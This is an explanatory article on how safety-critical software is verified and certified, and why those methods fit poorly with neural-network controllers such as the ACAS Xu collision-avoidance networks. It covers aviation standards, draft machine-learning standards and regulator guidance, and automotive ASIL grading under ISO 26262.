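# What "verified" means for neural-network controllers in aircraft and road vehicles

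## How safety-critical software is verified, and why a neural network does not fit

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, warns pilots of approaching traffic and applies the brakes in cars. Aviation has had a standard for developing such software since 1982, and road vehicles have a counterpart in ISO 26262. Both were developed around programs that engineers write by hand from written requirements. By contrast, an algorithm produces a neural network by adjusting thousands of numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of data. Researchers and manufacturers now want to use networks as controllers, which choose the next steering command or avoidance manoeuvre, and they often summarise their safety evidence with the word "verified". What "verified" can mean for a learned controller depends on what it already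 means for ordinary software.

### Verification, validation, certification and assurance

Suppose an aircraft's makers have written a requirement that its warning horn must sound whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up.

*Verification* means showing that a product meets its stated requirements. For the horn, engineers check that it sounds at 499 feet with the gear up and stays silent with the gear down. *Validation* means showing that those requirements are right for the intended use. If pilots need more warning than 500 feet gives them, the horn can pass every verification test and still fail to prevent a belly landing. *Certification* is an authority's formal acceptance that the product meets the rules that apply to it. *Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by recorded evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The horn's test results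 and the pilot trials behind the 500-foot figure both contribute to assurance.

### From requirement to tested code

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA publishes and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues with the same content as ED-12C. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts it as a means of compliance when certifying an aircraft type, and an applicant who uses it should satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level. According to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the standard's reasoning, the committee finished the current edition in 2011 as an update of the 1992 edition, DO-178B, rather than a rewrite. Explanations of the older edition's testing rules are therefore still useful.

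Developers begin with the system requirements, such as the sentence about the horn. They refine these into high-level software requirements, which specify which altitude signal to read, how fast to respond, and what to do if the signal drops out. For all but the less critical software, they refine these again into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. A programmer writes source code to match, and a compiler turns it into the program that runs on the aircraft. At every step, the developers record links in both directions, so they can trace requirements to code and tests to find any that nobody implemented, and trace code back to requirements to find any that nobody asked for.

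Each of these steps is verified, because any of them can introduce an error. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* summarises verification as reviews, tests against the requirements, and analysis where testing would be inconclusive or too expensive. The tests cover normal and abnormal inputs. Testers must work out the expected result from the requirement, not the code. A tester who starts from the code will tend to accept whatever it does as correct, and will never notice a requirement that the code does not implement.

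Requirements-based tests can still leave some code untested, because there are many ways to write code for the same requirement. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of software that monitors a traffic light. One programmer sets "red is on" when the red lamp is lit. Another sets it when neither green nor yellow is lit. The two versions agree when exactly one lamp is lit but differ when all the lamps are dark, and a tester who sees only the requirement does not know which version is in the product. So after running the tests, engineers measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. If no test reached a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no reason to be there.

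The measure comes in grades. Statement coverage means that the tests executed every statement at least once. Decision coverage means that every decision came out both true and false. The most demanding grade in the standard is *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, which adds that each condition inside a decision must affect the outcome by itself. Take the decision "if A or B, sound the alarm". Three tests achieve MC/DC:

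| Test | A | B | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | on |
| 2 | false | true | on |
| 3 | false | false | off |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in A, and the alarm changes, so A independently affects the result. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B. Plain decision coverage would need only tests 1 and 3, which would pass even if the programmer had forgotten B. A different pair, with both conditions true and then both false, makes each condition and the decision take both values, but it gives the same results for "A or B", "A and B", "A" alone and "B" alone. MC/DC avoids both weaknesses with a manageable number of tests. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n+1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

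None of this yields a probability that the software will fail. Engineers can calculate a relay's failure rate by measuring how often relays wear out, but Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* notes that there is no agreed method for calculating the failure rate of a design error. A design error is present in every copy of the software from the first day and shows up whenever an input triggers it. Hayhurst and colleagues likewise warn that statistical quality methods for physical devices do not carry over to software. DO-178C instead grades the rigour of the work, from level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, which has no objectives. Level C requires statement coverage, level B adds decision coverage, and level A adds MC/DC.

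This process gives confidence because competent people have looked for errors in enough independent ways that few dangerous ones should remain. DO-178C leaves most of that argument unstated, so Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct it. They found that it depends fundamentally on two things from outside the software process, a separate safety assessment and the system requirements. If the 500-foot figure is wrong, software that passes verification will still sound the horn too late.

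### What a neural network controller is

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, or nodes. The first layer holds the inputs, for instance the distance and speed of another aircraft. Each node in the next layer multiplies every incoming value by a number, its *weight*, adds the products together, and adds one more number, its *bias*. It then applies a fixed non-linear function. The networks in this field mostly use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If hᵢ stands for the list of values in hidden layer i, Wᵢ for its table of weights and bᵢ for its biases, then

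hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The calculation repeats layer by layer until the last layer produces the outputs, such as one score for each possible manoeuvre.

Each ReLU adds a place where the network's function can bend. For example, suppose one input x feeds two hidden nodes, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output adds them. The result is the absolute value of x, which bends at zero. Without the ReLUs, the two terms would be x and −x and would cancel. In general, a network without ReLUs can compute only a straight-line function of its inputs.

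Engineers set the weights of a real network by training it rather than by hand. Training starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on many examples, and combines the errors into a single number, the *loss*. It then slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. The engineers choose the data, the number of layers and the loss, and the weights follow from those choices. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision to use such a component as a compromise, since explicit decision logic is often easier to inspect and verify, while learned components typically scale better.

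### Where the established process breaks

Traceability fails for a neural network's individual weights. In the horn's program, a reviewer can trace the number 500 to the sentence it came from. In the four-weight network above, a patient reader could still work out what each number is for. But a network with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 nodes and five outputs, which is small by current standards, has 13,305 weights and biases, and none of them has its own requirement. A reviewer can trace only the network as a whole to its purpose. The reviewer can therefore check that the file contains the numbers that training produced, but has nothing to compare any individual number with to decide whether it is correct.

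Structural coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network and gives almost no evidence that the network behaves correctly. The code that runs a network is typically a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies max(0, x), using the same few lines for every node. Almost any input makes some nodes positive and others negative, so a single run executes every statement and takes the decision in max(0, x) both ways. Because that decision has only one condition, the run also satisfies MC/DC. The same code with the weights of a badly trained network would produce the same coverage report. The run also tests only one pattern of positive and negative nodes, while a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns and computes a different linear formula in each. Many of these patterns can never occur, but those that can are still far too many for testers to list by hand.

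This removes the half of the argument that structural coverage was supposed to supply. For ordinary software, requirements-based tests show that the intended functions work, and coverage gives grounds for thinking that the code contains no unintended ones. In a network, unintended behaviour is encoded in the weights, and it can appear between two test inputs that both gave the right answer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper on proving properties of networks, starts from the observation that small changes to an input can make a network react in unexpected and incorrect ways.

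The aviation industry has documented this mismatch. In 2019 SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on machine learning. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988 (ER-022 in EUROCAE's edition), reviewed the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems and assessed whether they are compatible with a typical machine-learning development process. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which the committee prepared for an FAA meeting, summarizes the gap in three contrasts. Conventional engineering works from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, whereas machine learning works from data. People design conventional software for others to read and audit, but people cannot directly understand the design of a trained model. Conventional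 source code traces to functional requirements, but the low-level design produced by training does not trace directly to functional needs. These contrasts mean that the usual ways of checking how well software performs are not available for a network, though they do not imply that it performs worse than hand-written code. The committee has since been drafting a standard to fill the gap.

Working habits also differ, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) names as a recurring obstacle. DO-178C projects move through documented phases, each with its own approvals. Machine-learning teams train a network, look at its errors, change the data and train again. Each round can change every weight, so little of the evidence about the last version carries over to the new one.

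The remaining difficulty is specifying the requirement. Teams often train a network because they cannot write down the rule they want, or because the rule is too large to use. The requirement then amounts to "behave as in these examples", which does not specify what should happen between the examples or how many deviations are tolerable. The case researchers have studied most closely is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which the examples come from an enormous table.

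### ACAS Xu and its networks

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that warns of nearby traffic. Its intended successor is a family of systems called ACAS X, which includes ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. The designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next situations with given probabilities and penalties. Rather than write avoidance rules directly, they had a computer score each manoeuvre in each situation in advance and stored the scores in a lookup table. In flight, the system finds the table entry nearest to the current situation and issues the *advisory* with the best score.

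Seven quantities describe the situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading relative to the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship), the speeds of both, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system can give five horizontal advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is necessary, weak left and weak right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right, at 3 degrees per second.

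The table of scores was too large for older avionics hardware. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the original took hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 still left 600 million numbers, five scores for each of 120 million situations, which took over 2 gigabytes. They aimed for less than 120 megabytes so that the system could run on older hardware and manufacturers would not have to pay to certify new computers. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which reduced the storage to 2.4 megabytes.

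The network's agreement with the table depended heavily on the loss function. When the team penalised all score errors equally, the network kept the table's choice in only 72–74% of the situations where the table called for a turn. The best and second-best scores are often close, so a small error can swap them. Agreement rose to 90–94% with a loss that gave a heavier penalty to errors that could change the ranking. This design decision changed the advisory in many of the situations where a turn was necessary, yet it would not have appeared in any requirement in the DO-178C sense.

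The single large network took 50 times as long to produce an advisory as the table did. To speed this up, Julian and colleagues divided the situations by time to loss of vertical separation and by previous advisory, which gave 45 combinations, and trained a small network for each. An early set of these 45 networks became the standard test case for verification research after Katz and colleagues used it. Each network takes the five remaining quantities as inputs, has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and outputs five scores, one per advisory. In this set, the advisory with the *lowest* score is selected. Julian and colleagues' description of the table uses the opposite convention, so properties written for the networks have to account for the difference.

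Matching the table may not be the right requirement. In one simulated encounter that Julian and colleagues show, the network turned the aircraft the opposite way from the table and avoided a near collision that the table did not. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the final version of the small networks had near collisions at a rate of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table. Chance could account for a gap that small, so the result supports calling the networks about as safe as the table in simulation, but not safer. An earlier version was clearly worse, at 1.846. The team also stated that simulating even millions of situations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every situation.

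### The five parts of a verification claim

A proof can cover all situations in a stated range, and Katz and colleagues set out to supply such proofs. Their tool, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a property, and if it can establish that no such input exists, the property holds. One of their results makes a good model for a *verification claim*, because it is possible to fill in all five parts that such a claim needs:

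| Part | In this case |
|---|---|
| Object | 42 of the 45 early-prototype ACAS Xu networks |
| Property | The network never outputs "clear of conflict" |
| Range of inputs | The intruder is directly ahead, within stated numerical bounds |
| Method | Exhaustive search with Reluplex, using floating-point arithmetic |
| Assumptions | Rounding errors in the tool did not affect the result; the sensor values are right; the aircraft carries these same weights |

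A verification claim changes if any part of it changes, including the system it covers, and several different systems have nearly the same name. The 2018 networks of Julian and colleagues have 45 nodes per hidden layer, while the set that Katz and colleagues checked has 50. Many later papers use HCAS and VCAS, open-source systems inspired by the early prototypes. A proof about HCAS does not apply to a product built to the ACAS Xu standard. In the HCAS version that Christensen and colleagues used, both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second, and the full ACAS X standards cover up to four orders of magnitude more situations.

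The property being checked needs as much care. Katz and colleagues also checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever receive the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower, and found that it could in 35 of 36 networks. They judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so one that has been advising a turn may continue to do so. The property itself was wrong, a validation failure that came to light only when the researchers tried to verify it. Another violation was a real fault. For an input with large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", Reluplex found that one network's output was inconsistent with the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

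The team took five arbitrary inputs to one network and tested how far their values could shift before the advisory changed. At one of these points, they proved that no shift of up to 0.025 could change the advisory, but found a shift within 0.05 that did. Whether the network is robust at this point therefore depends on the size of the shift allowed, which a claim of robustness needs to state.

How far a result can be trusted depends on the method behind it. A test campaign and a proof may both be called "verified", and a proof also depends on the tool that produced it. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and added checks on the accumulated rounding error, but they acknowledged that these checks do not guarantee soundness, so the tool could report a false property as proved. Tools can also run out of time. For one property, Reluplex settled 41 networks but reached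 no answer on the other four, so the property was neither proved nor disproved for those four.

The claim holds only under its assumptions. All of these results concern a network's output for a given input. They do not establish that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision, and Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

Without the five parts, two true findings about the same networks can seem to contradict each other. Katz and colleagues proved that most of the ACAS Xu networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with lookup tables, entry by entry. The networks' advisories matched the table's in 92–99% of the situations where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those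 where it calls for a turn. Part of that disagreement may come from a different edition of the table, since the paper's table holds about 450 million situations and Julian and colleagues' held 120 million. People who had read only one of the findings could disagree about whether the networks are verified, even though the findings concern different properties over different ranges of inputs.

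## Setting the required level of assurance for an aircraft function

The amount of evidence a network needs depends on how much harm its errors could cause. Aircraft developers assess this before they design any software, grading each possible failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The grade determines the design assurance level, which sets how many DO-178C objectives the software team must satisfy: 71 at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. A grade that requires level A or B can stop a project that uses a learned component, because neither the draft industry standard nor current European guidance goes above level C.

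### From failure condition to assurance level

Two companion documents describe the process. ARP4754B (ED-79B in Europe) covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A (ED-135) covers safety assessment methods.

Analysts begin with a *functional hazard assessment*. They list the aircraft's functions, such as braking on the runway, and ask what would happen if each one stopped, worked wrongly, or operated when nobody wanted it. Each answer is a *failure condition*, which they classify by its effect, taking into account the phase of flight and whether the crew would notice. The class does not depend at this stage on how engineers intend to build the function, so a neural network starts with the same class as the program or lookup table it replaces.

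| Class | Typical effect | Probability target per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | At most inconvenience | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
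| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |

These targets apply to large aeroplanes. Regulators derived the strictest one from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of them due to aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one accident in ten million flight hours for all system failures. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would suffer a given catastrophic failure about once in 333 years. The FAA asks less of small aircraft. Under its advisory circular AC 23.1309-1E, a catastrophic failure condition on the simplest single-engine aeroplanes has a target of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and needs only level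 C.

The probability target covers parts that break at a measurable rate, and the assurance level covers design errors, which have no such rate. Engineers check the target with a *fault tree*, which traces a failure condition back to the parts whose failures could combine to produce it. If the condition occurs only when two independent sensors fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 10,000 hours, its probability in any given hour is about 10⁻⁸. The assurance level requires more rigorous work where the effect of a failure is worse.

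Under ARP4754B, developers assign a level first to the function and then to each software or hardware item that carries it out. An item can have a lower level than its function if a second, independent item would also have to go wrong to cause the failure condition. If that condition is catastrophic, developers may, broadly, build one item to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. This rule gives developers a reason to pair a network with a simpler monitor that can override it.

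### Grading a collision-avoidance advisory

An assessment of an unmanned aircraft whose autopilot follows turn advisories like those of ACAS Xu might assign the classes below. A real applicant would have to agree on them with the regulator.

| Failure condition | Effect | Class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system orders a turn when no aircraft is near | A short deviation and some extra work for air traffic controllers | Minor | D |
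| The system stops, and the remote pilot receives a warning | The pilot asks controllers for more separation | Major | C |
| The system stays at "clear of conflict" during a real conflict | A main protection is missing and nobody knows | Hazardous | B |
| The system turns the aircraft into the path of an intruder | Collision | Catastrophic | A |

The function takes the level of its worst failure condition, which here is A. An applicant might argue that the failure condition in the last row is only hazardous, because the other aircraft has a crew who can look out and its own avoidance system. That would lower the function to B. An argument for C seems difficult to make.

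A design error in the network could cause the last two failures even if all the hardware worked correctly. Katz and colleagues proved that most of the ACAS Xu networks never output "clear of conflict" for an intruder straight ahead. Their proof is evidence about the third row for some situations, but not about the fourth, because a network that never outputs "clear of conflict" can still advise a turn in the wrong direction.

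The probability target also has to account for how often the system is needed. Suppose the aircraft comes close enough to another to need an advisory once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep collisions caused by wrong turns below 10⁻⁹ per hour, such collisions must occur in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, since 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹. Julian and colleagues measured 1.451 near collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters for their networks, and almost the same rate for the lookup table. These rates can't be compared directly with the limit, because a near collision can happen even when the system does what its designers intended, for instance if an intruder manoeuvres too late for any advisory to help.

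The comparison raises the question of whether a wrong output from a network counts as a design error or as a failure with a rate. In slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE treated a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and attributed random failures only to the hardware that runs it. The same slides equated safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of some error. The two positions are compatible if the requirement states the tolerable error rate in advance. A network that meets that rate is then "correct", even though some of its outputs are wrong.

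Giving the network a smaller role can lower the required level of assurance. Daedalean, a Swiss company, has developed a camera-based system that uses a neural network to detect other aircraft. According to AOPA, the US pilots' association, the version called PilotEye backs up existing traffic-avoidance systems by scanning for things like birds, gliders and parachutes and alerting the pilot. The pilot decides what to do. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) gives the target for PilotEye and its helicopter counterpart as level C.

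### The draft standard for learned components

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee on machine learning is writing ARP6983, or ED-324, to fit between ARP4754B and the existing software and hardware standards. The new standard keeps the hazard assessment and adds a development process for a *machine learning constituent*, a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. Developers treat this set as one unit for assurance. For ACAS Xu, the constituent would presumably include the 45 networks, the code that scales their sensor inputs, and the code that chooses which network to use. A constituent can contain several software and hardware items or be part of a single one. The boundary matters because an error in the scaling code can produce a wrong advisory even when the network is correct.

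Draft 7, which the committee described in August 2025, sets three limits on the first issue:

- The developers must train the model by *supervised learning*, in which every training example comes with the desired answer.
- Training must take place offline, so that the model does not change in service.
- The level must be no higher than C, or the corresponding grade for air traffic management equipment on the ground.

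Within these limits, the number of objectives and the amount of evidence required increase with the severity of a failure's effects. The first issue does not cover human factors or information security.

The standard will have no legal force of its own. Pai (2023) explains in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, that the committee wants regulators to endorse the standard as an acceptable means of compliance. DO-178C has this status, so applicants know in advance what evidence the regulator will accept. Without that endorsement, a company that follows the draft still has to persuade the regulator that doing so is enough.

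Publication has taken far longer than the committee planned. It began work in 2019 and, according to SAE Update (2024), had reached draft 5B by December 2023. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments from August to mid-September. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December. The page gave June 2027 for the companion report on use cases, which the committee had earlier planned for the second quarter of 2026. Companies may therefore have the standard for about six months before they have its worked examples.

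### European guidance and the AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in 2024, explains what the agency expects to ask of applicants. It is organised around *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities for finding and correcting errors in the data and training. The paper also classifies applications by how much they leave to people, on a scale separate from the design assurance levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by suggesting a turn on a display. Level 2 systems work with a person and may act under human oversight. Issue 2 covers both levels but leaves Level 3, advanced automation with little or no human intervention, for later.

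The paper is not binding. EASA states that it is not yet definitive guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. It applies to a project when the agency cites it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the agency and an applicant will deal with an unusual question. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and US approaches from the viewpoint of three manufacturers. It reports that EASA will at first accept only learned components that were trained offline by supervised learning and contain no items at level A or B. The agency also refuses to lower a component's level merely because it is part of a larger system. An applicant therefore cannot use the independence rule in ARP4754B simply by pointing to the other parts around the network.

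On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AVweb, the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Neither proposal is binding until EASA adopts the final texts.

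EASA has proposed extending its guidance to Level 3 and more techniques, including *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trying actions, usually in simulation, and receiving a numerical reward. It released the draft, Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). In its announcement, EASA (2026) called this the last concept paper under its current roadmap and asked for comments by 12 August. The guidance on reinforcement learning is therefore still a consultation draft of a non-binding document.

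The EU AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly. It imposes its high-risk requirements, which include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness, directly on products such as toys and medical devices. For a separate list of products that includes civil aviation, it relies on sector legislation. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements.

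The Digital Omnibus, an amending law applicable from 27 July 2026, changed when the obligations for high-risk AI take effect. They now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI used as safety components in products, and from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure (Mondaq, 2026). Any resulting design requirement for an avionics maker has to come from aviation rules that are still in draft, so the 2028 date does not create one by itself. The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A function that only assists users or optimises performance is no longer automatically high-risk if its failure does not endanger health or safety.

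The delay to ED-324 affects this work too. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern about the standard is whether it will be ready in time to support the rulemaking.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA began with individual applications and intends to generalise from them later. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out a strategy but no detailed certification rules. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The agency plans to approve only learned AI at first. It wants companies to start with low-criticality functions, such as those at level D, and to use existing safety processes except where these are clearly inadequate.

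In practice, an applicant agrees on an *issue paper* with the FAA, which records how one project will show compliance on a novel point and is binding only for that project. Collins Aerospace used one for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, in which a compact neural network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function because it was only level D and the pilot would always make the decision. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the origin of the training data, the training procedure and the test results. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations.

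Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the FAA also considers ED-324 too focused on the development process and not enough on the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of that model, including its expected error, the confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The earlier test of how far an ACAS Xu input can shift before the advisory changes measures this kind of sensitivity. DO-178C is mostly about process, so the FAA would be asking for more direct evidence about a learned component than it does about ordinary software. That seems reasonable, because tracing and coverage provide so little evidence for a network.

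Since the roadmap, the FAA has published research on other ways to make the argument. Paul, Prince and colleagues try out *Overarching Properties* on an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. In this approach, an applicant argues directly that the intended behaviour is right, that the product implements it, and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. Their report does not commit the FAA to accept such an argument. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, a Military & Aerospace Electronics article online in July 2026, describes guidance from both regulators as still under development.

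### Does the cap at level C make sense?

The committee says the cap protects against the uncertainties of a new technology. Regulators took part in the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B. They attribute EASA's similar limit to a lack of operational experience and of accepted assurance techniques, and expect the agency to revisit the limit as techniques improve.

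One objection to the cap is that it excludes the functions where a better controller could save the most lives. On large aircraft, any function whose failure could kill people is above level C, and that includes most collision-avoidance decisions. For instance, a developer could not use the first issue of ED-324 to certify the ACAS Xu networks for the unmanned aircraft in the example above.

The cap also encourages companies to put a pilot between the network and the controls, since a pilot who can catch errors makes a lower class easier to justify. The safety of this arrangement depends on how well the pilot checks the network's output. EASA warns in its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities that people may trust a system too much, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

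However, it is not clear what a level B team would do with a network that a level C team would not. With ordinary software, much of the difference between the levels is stricter structural coverage and more independent checking. Independent reviewers can still help with a network, but the stricter coverage adds almost nothing. Mathematical proof is the natural candidate to fill the gap, but so far the proofs for the ACAS Xu networks concern particular outputs, not whether aircraft collide. Until regulators and industry agree on extra evidence for the higher levels, a level B label would be weak evidence of a network's safety.

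This supports the cap as a temporary rule, but it does not show that level C is the right boundary for every network. The limit depends only on the consequences of failure, not on how easy the network is to analyse. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. A network that finds aircraft in camera images has an input for every pixel, and nobody can write down precisely which images contain an aircraft. The ACAS Xu network is much easier to specify and to prove things about, but the camera network is the one that can qualify under the cap, because its role is less critical.

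The draft standard also excludes reinforcement learning, which may be the greater obstacle for controllers. Many researchers train controllers this way because there is no set of correct actions for the controller to copy. The draft relies on checks of a dataset and its labels, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data as it learns, and the reward defines much of what it is required to do. The committee has left the technique to a second issue of the standard. EUROCAE plans to publish a gap analysis in June 2027, so an agreed standard for such controllers is probably years away.

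The ACAS Xu networks avoid this obstacle because the lookup table supplied the correct scores for supervised learning. They meet the limits on training and fail only on the level of assurance. A company with a controller trained by reinforcement learning could try something similar by training a second network to copy it. The second network would be trained by supervised learning, but on examples from a controller whose behaviour nobody had shown to be correct. The company would still have to validate that behaviour before the copy's agreement with it could count as evidence of safety.

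### What regulators have approved

The clearest agreement so far is for the Collins altitude function. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the FAA project number of the approved issue paper, which applies to several of the agency's equipment standards. The approval establishes that the FAA has accepted a method of showing compliance for a neural network at level D, but not that it has approved a finished product containing the network.

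Daedalean's traffic detector is further up the scale, and its expected approval date has slipped repeatedly. *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Daedalean's partner Avidyne was aiming for FAA certification of PilotEye that year. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025. By June 2025, according to AIN, the FAA and EASA had completed two of the four audits, and the company expected to finish by the end of the year. CAPA's news summary *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* then cited EASA's AI programme manager as saying that an AI-based traffic detection system, probably Daedalean's, might be certified early in 2026.

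That approval does not appear to have been publicly announced by October 2026. It could have been granted without publicity, but that would be surprising for a product that Daedalean had promoted as probably the first safety-critical machine-learning system in civil aviation. Destinus, a Dutch company, announced in August 2025 that it would buy Daedalean, and Aerospace Testing International reports that the new owner plans to continue the civil work while expanding into defence.

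## Setting the required level of assurance for a road vehicle function

Car makers also grade a function by the harm its errors could cause, but they divide the work among three ISO documents. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) distinguish the three in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*. ISO 26262 covers whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly, ISO 21448 covers whether that function is safe enough as specified, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers whether people can trust an AI system's decisions.

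Automatic emergency braking raises all three questions. The system uses a camera to detect an imminent collision, then brakes. It might brake on an empty road because a chip has failed or a programmer made a mistake. It might also do so when the hardware works and the code runs as intended, because its neural network misclassifies the shadow under a bridge as a stopped lorry.

### ISO 26262: when something malfunctions

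Analysts start from a malfunction, such as full braking with nothing ahead, and combine it with the driving situations in which it could happen. They rate each combination on three factors.

| Factor | Question | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could it injure people? | S1: light or moderate injuries; S2: severe injuries, survival probable; S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | How often is the car in this situation? | E1: very rarely; E2: under 1% of driving time; E3: 1–10%; E4: over 10% |
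| Controllability | Could the driver or others avoid the harm? | C1: at least 99% could; C2: at least 90%; C3: fewer than 90% |

A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and adding the class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any lower total means "QM", for quality management, and the maker's ordinary quality process is enough.

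Take a car at 120 km/h with another car one second behind it. The first car brakes without cause at 9 m/s². If the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car still hits the first with a speed difference of about 49 km/h. An analyst might rate this and two other situations as follows:

| Full braking without cause | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
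|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a motorway, with a car one second behind | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |
| In town at 50 km/h, with a car at a normal distance behind | S1 | E4 | C2 | A |
| On an icy bend with oncoming traffic | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |

The analyst then writes a *safety goal*, such as "the car shall not brake hard without cause", which takes the highest of these levels, ASIL C. The result depends on the analyst's judgement. Another analyst might think that drivers spend more than a tenth of their time with someone that close behind, which would raise the exposure to E4 and the safety goal to ASIL D.

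The ASIL determines how rigorous the later work must be. For random hardware faults, ISO 26262 sets the target rate for violating a safety goal below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL C. Like DO-178C, it sets no failure rate for design errors in software. Instead, it recommends stricter methods at higher levels, including MC/DC at ASIL D, but MC/DC gives little evidence about a neural network in either a car or an aircraft.

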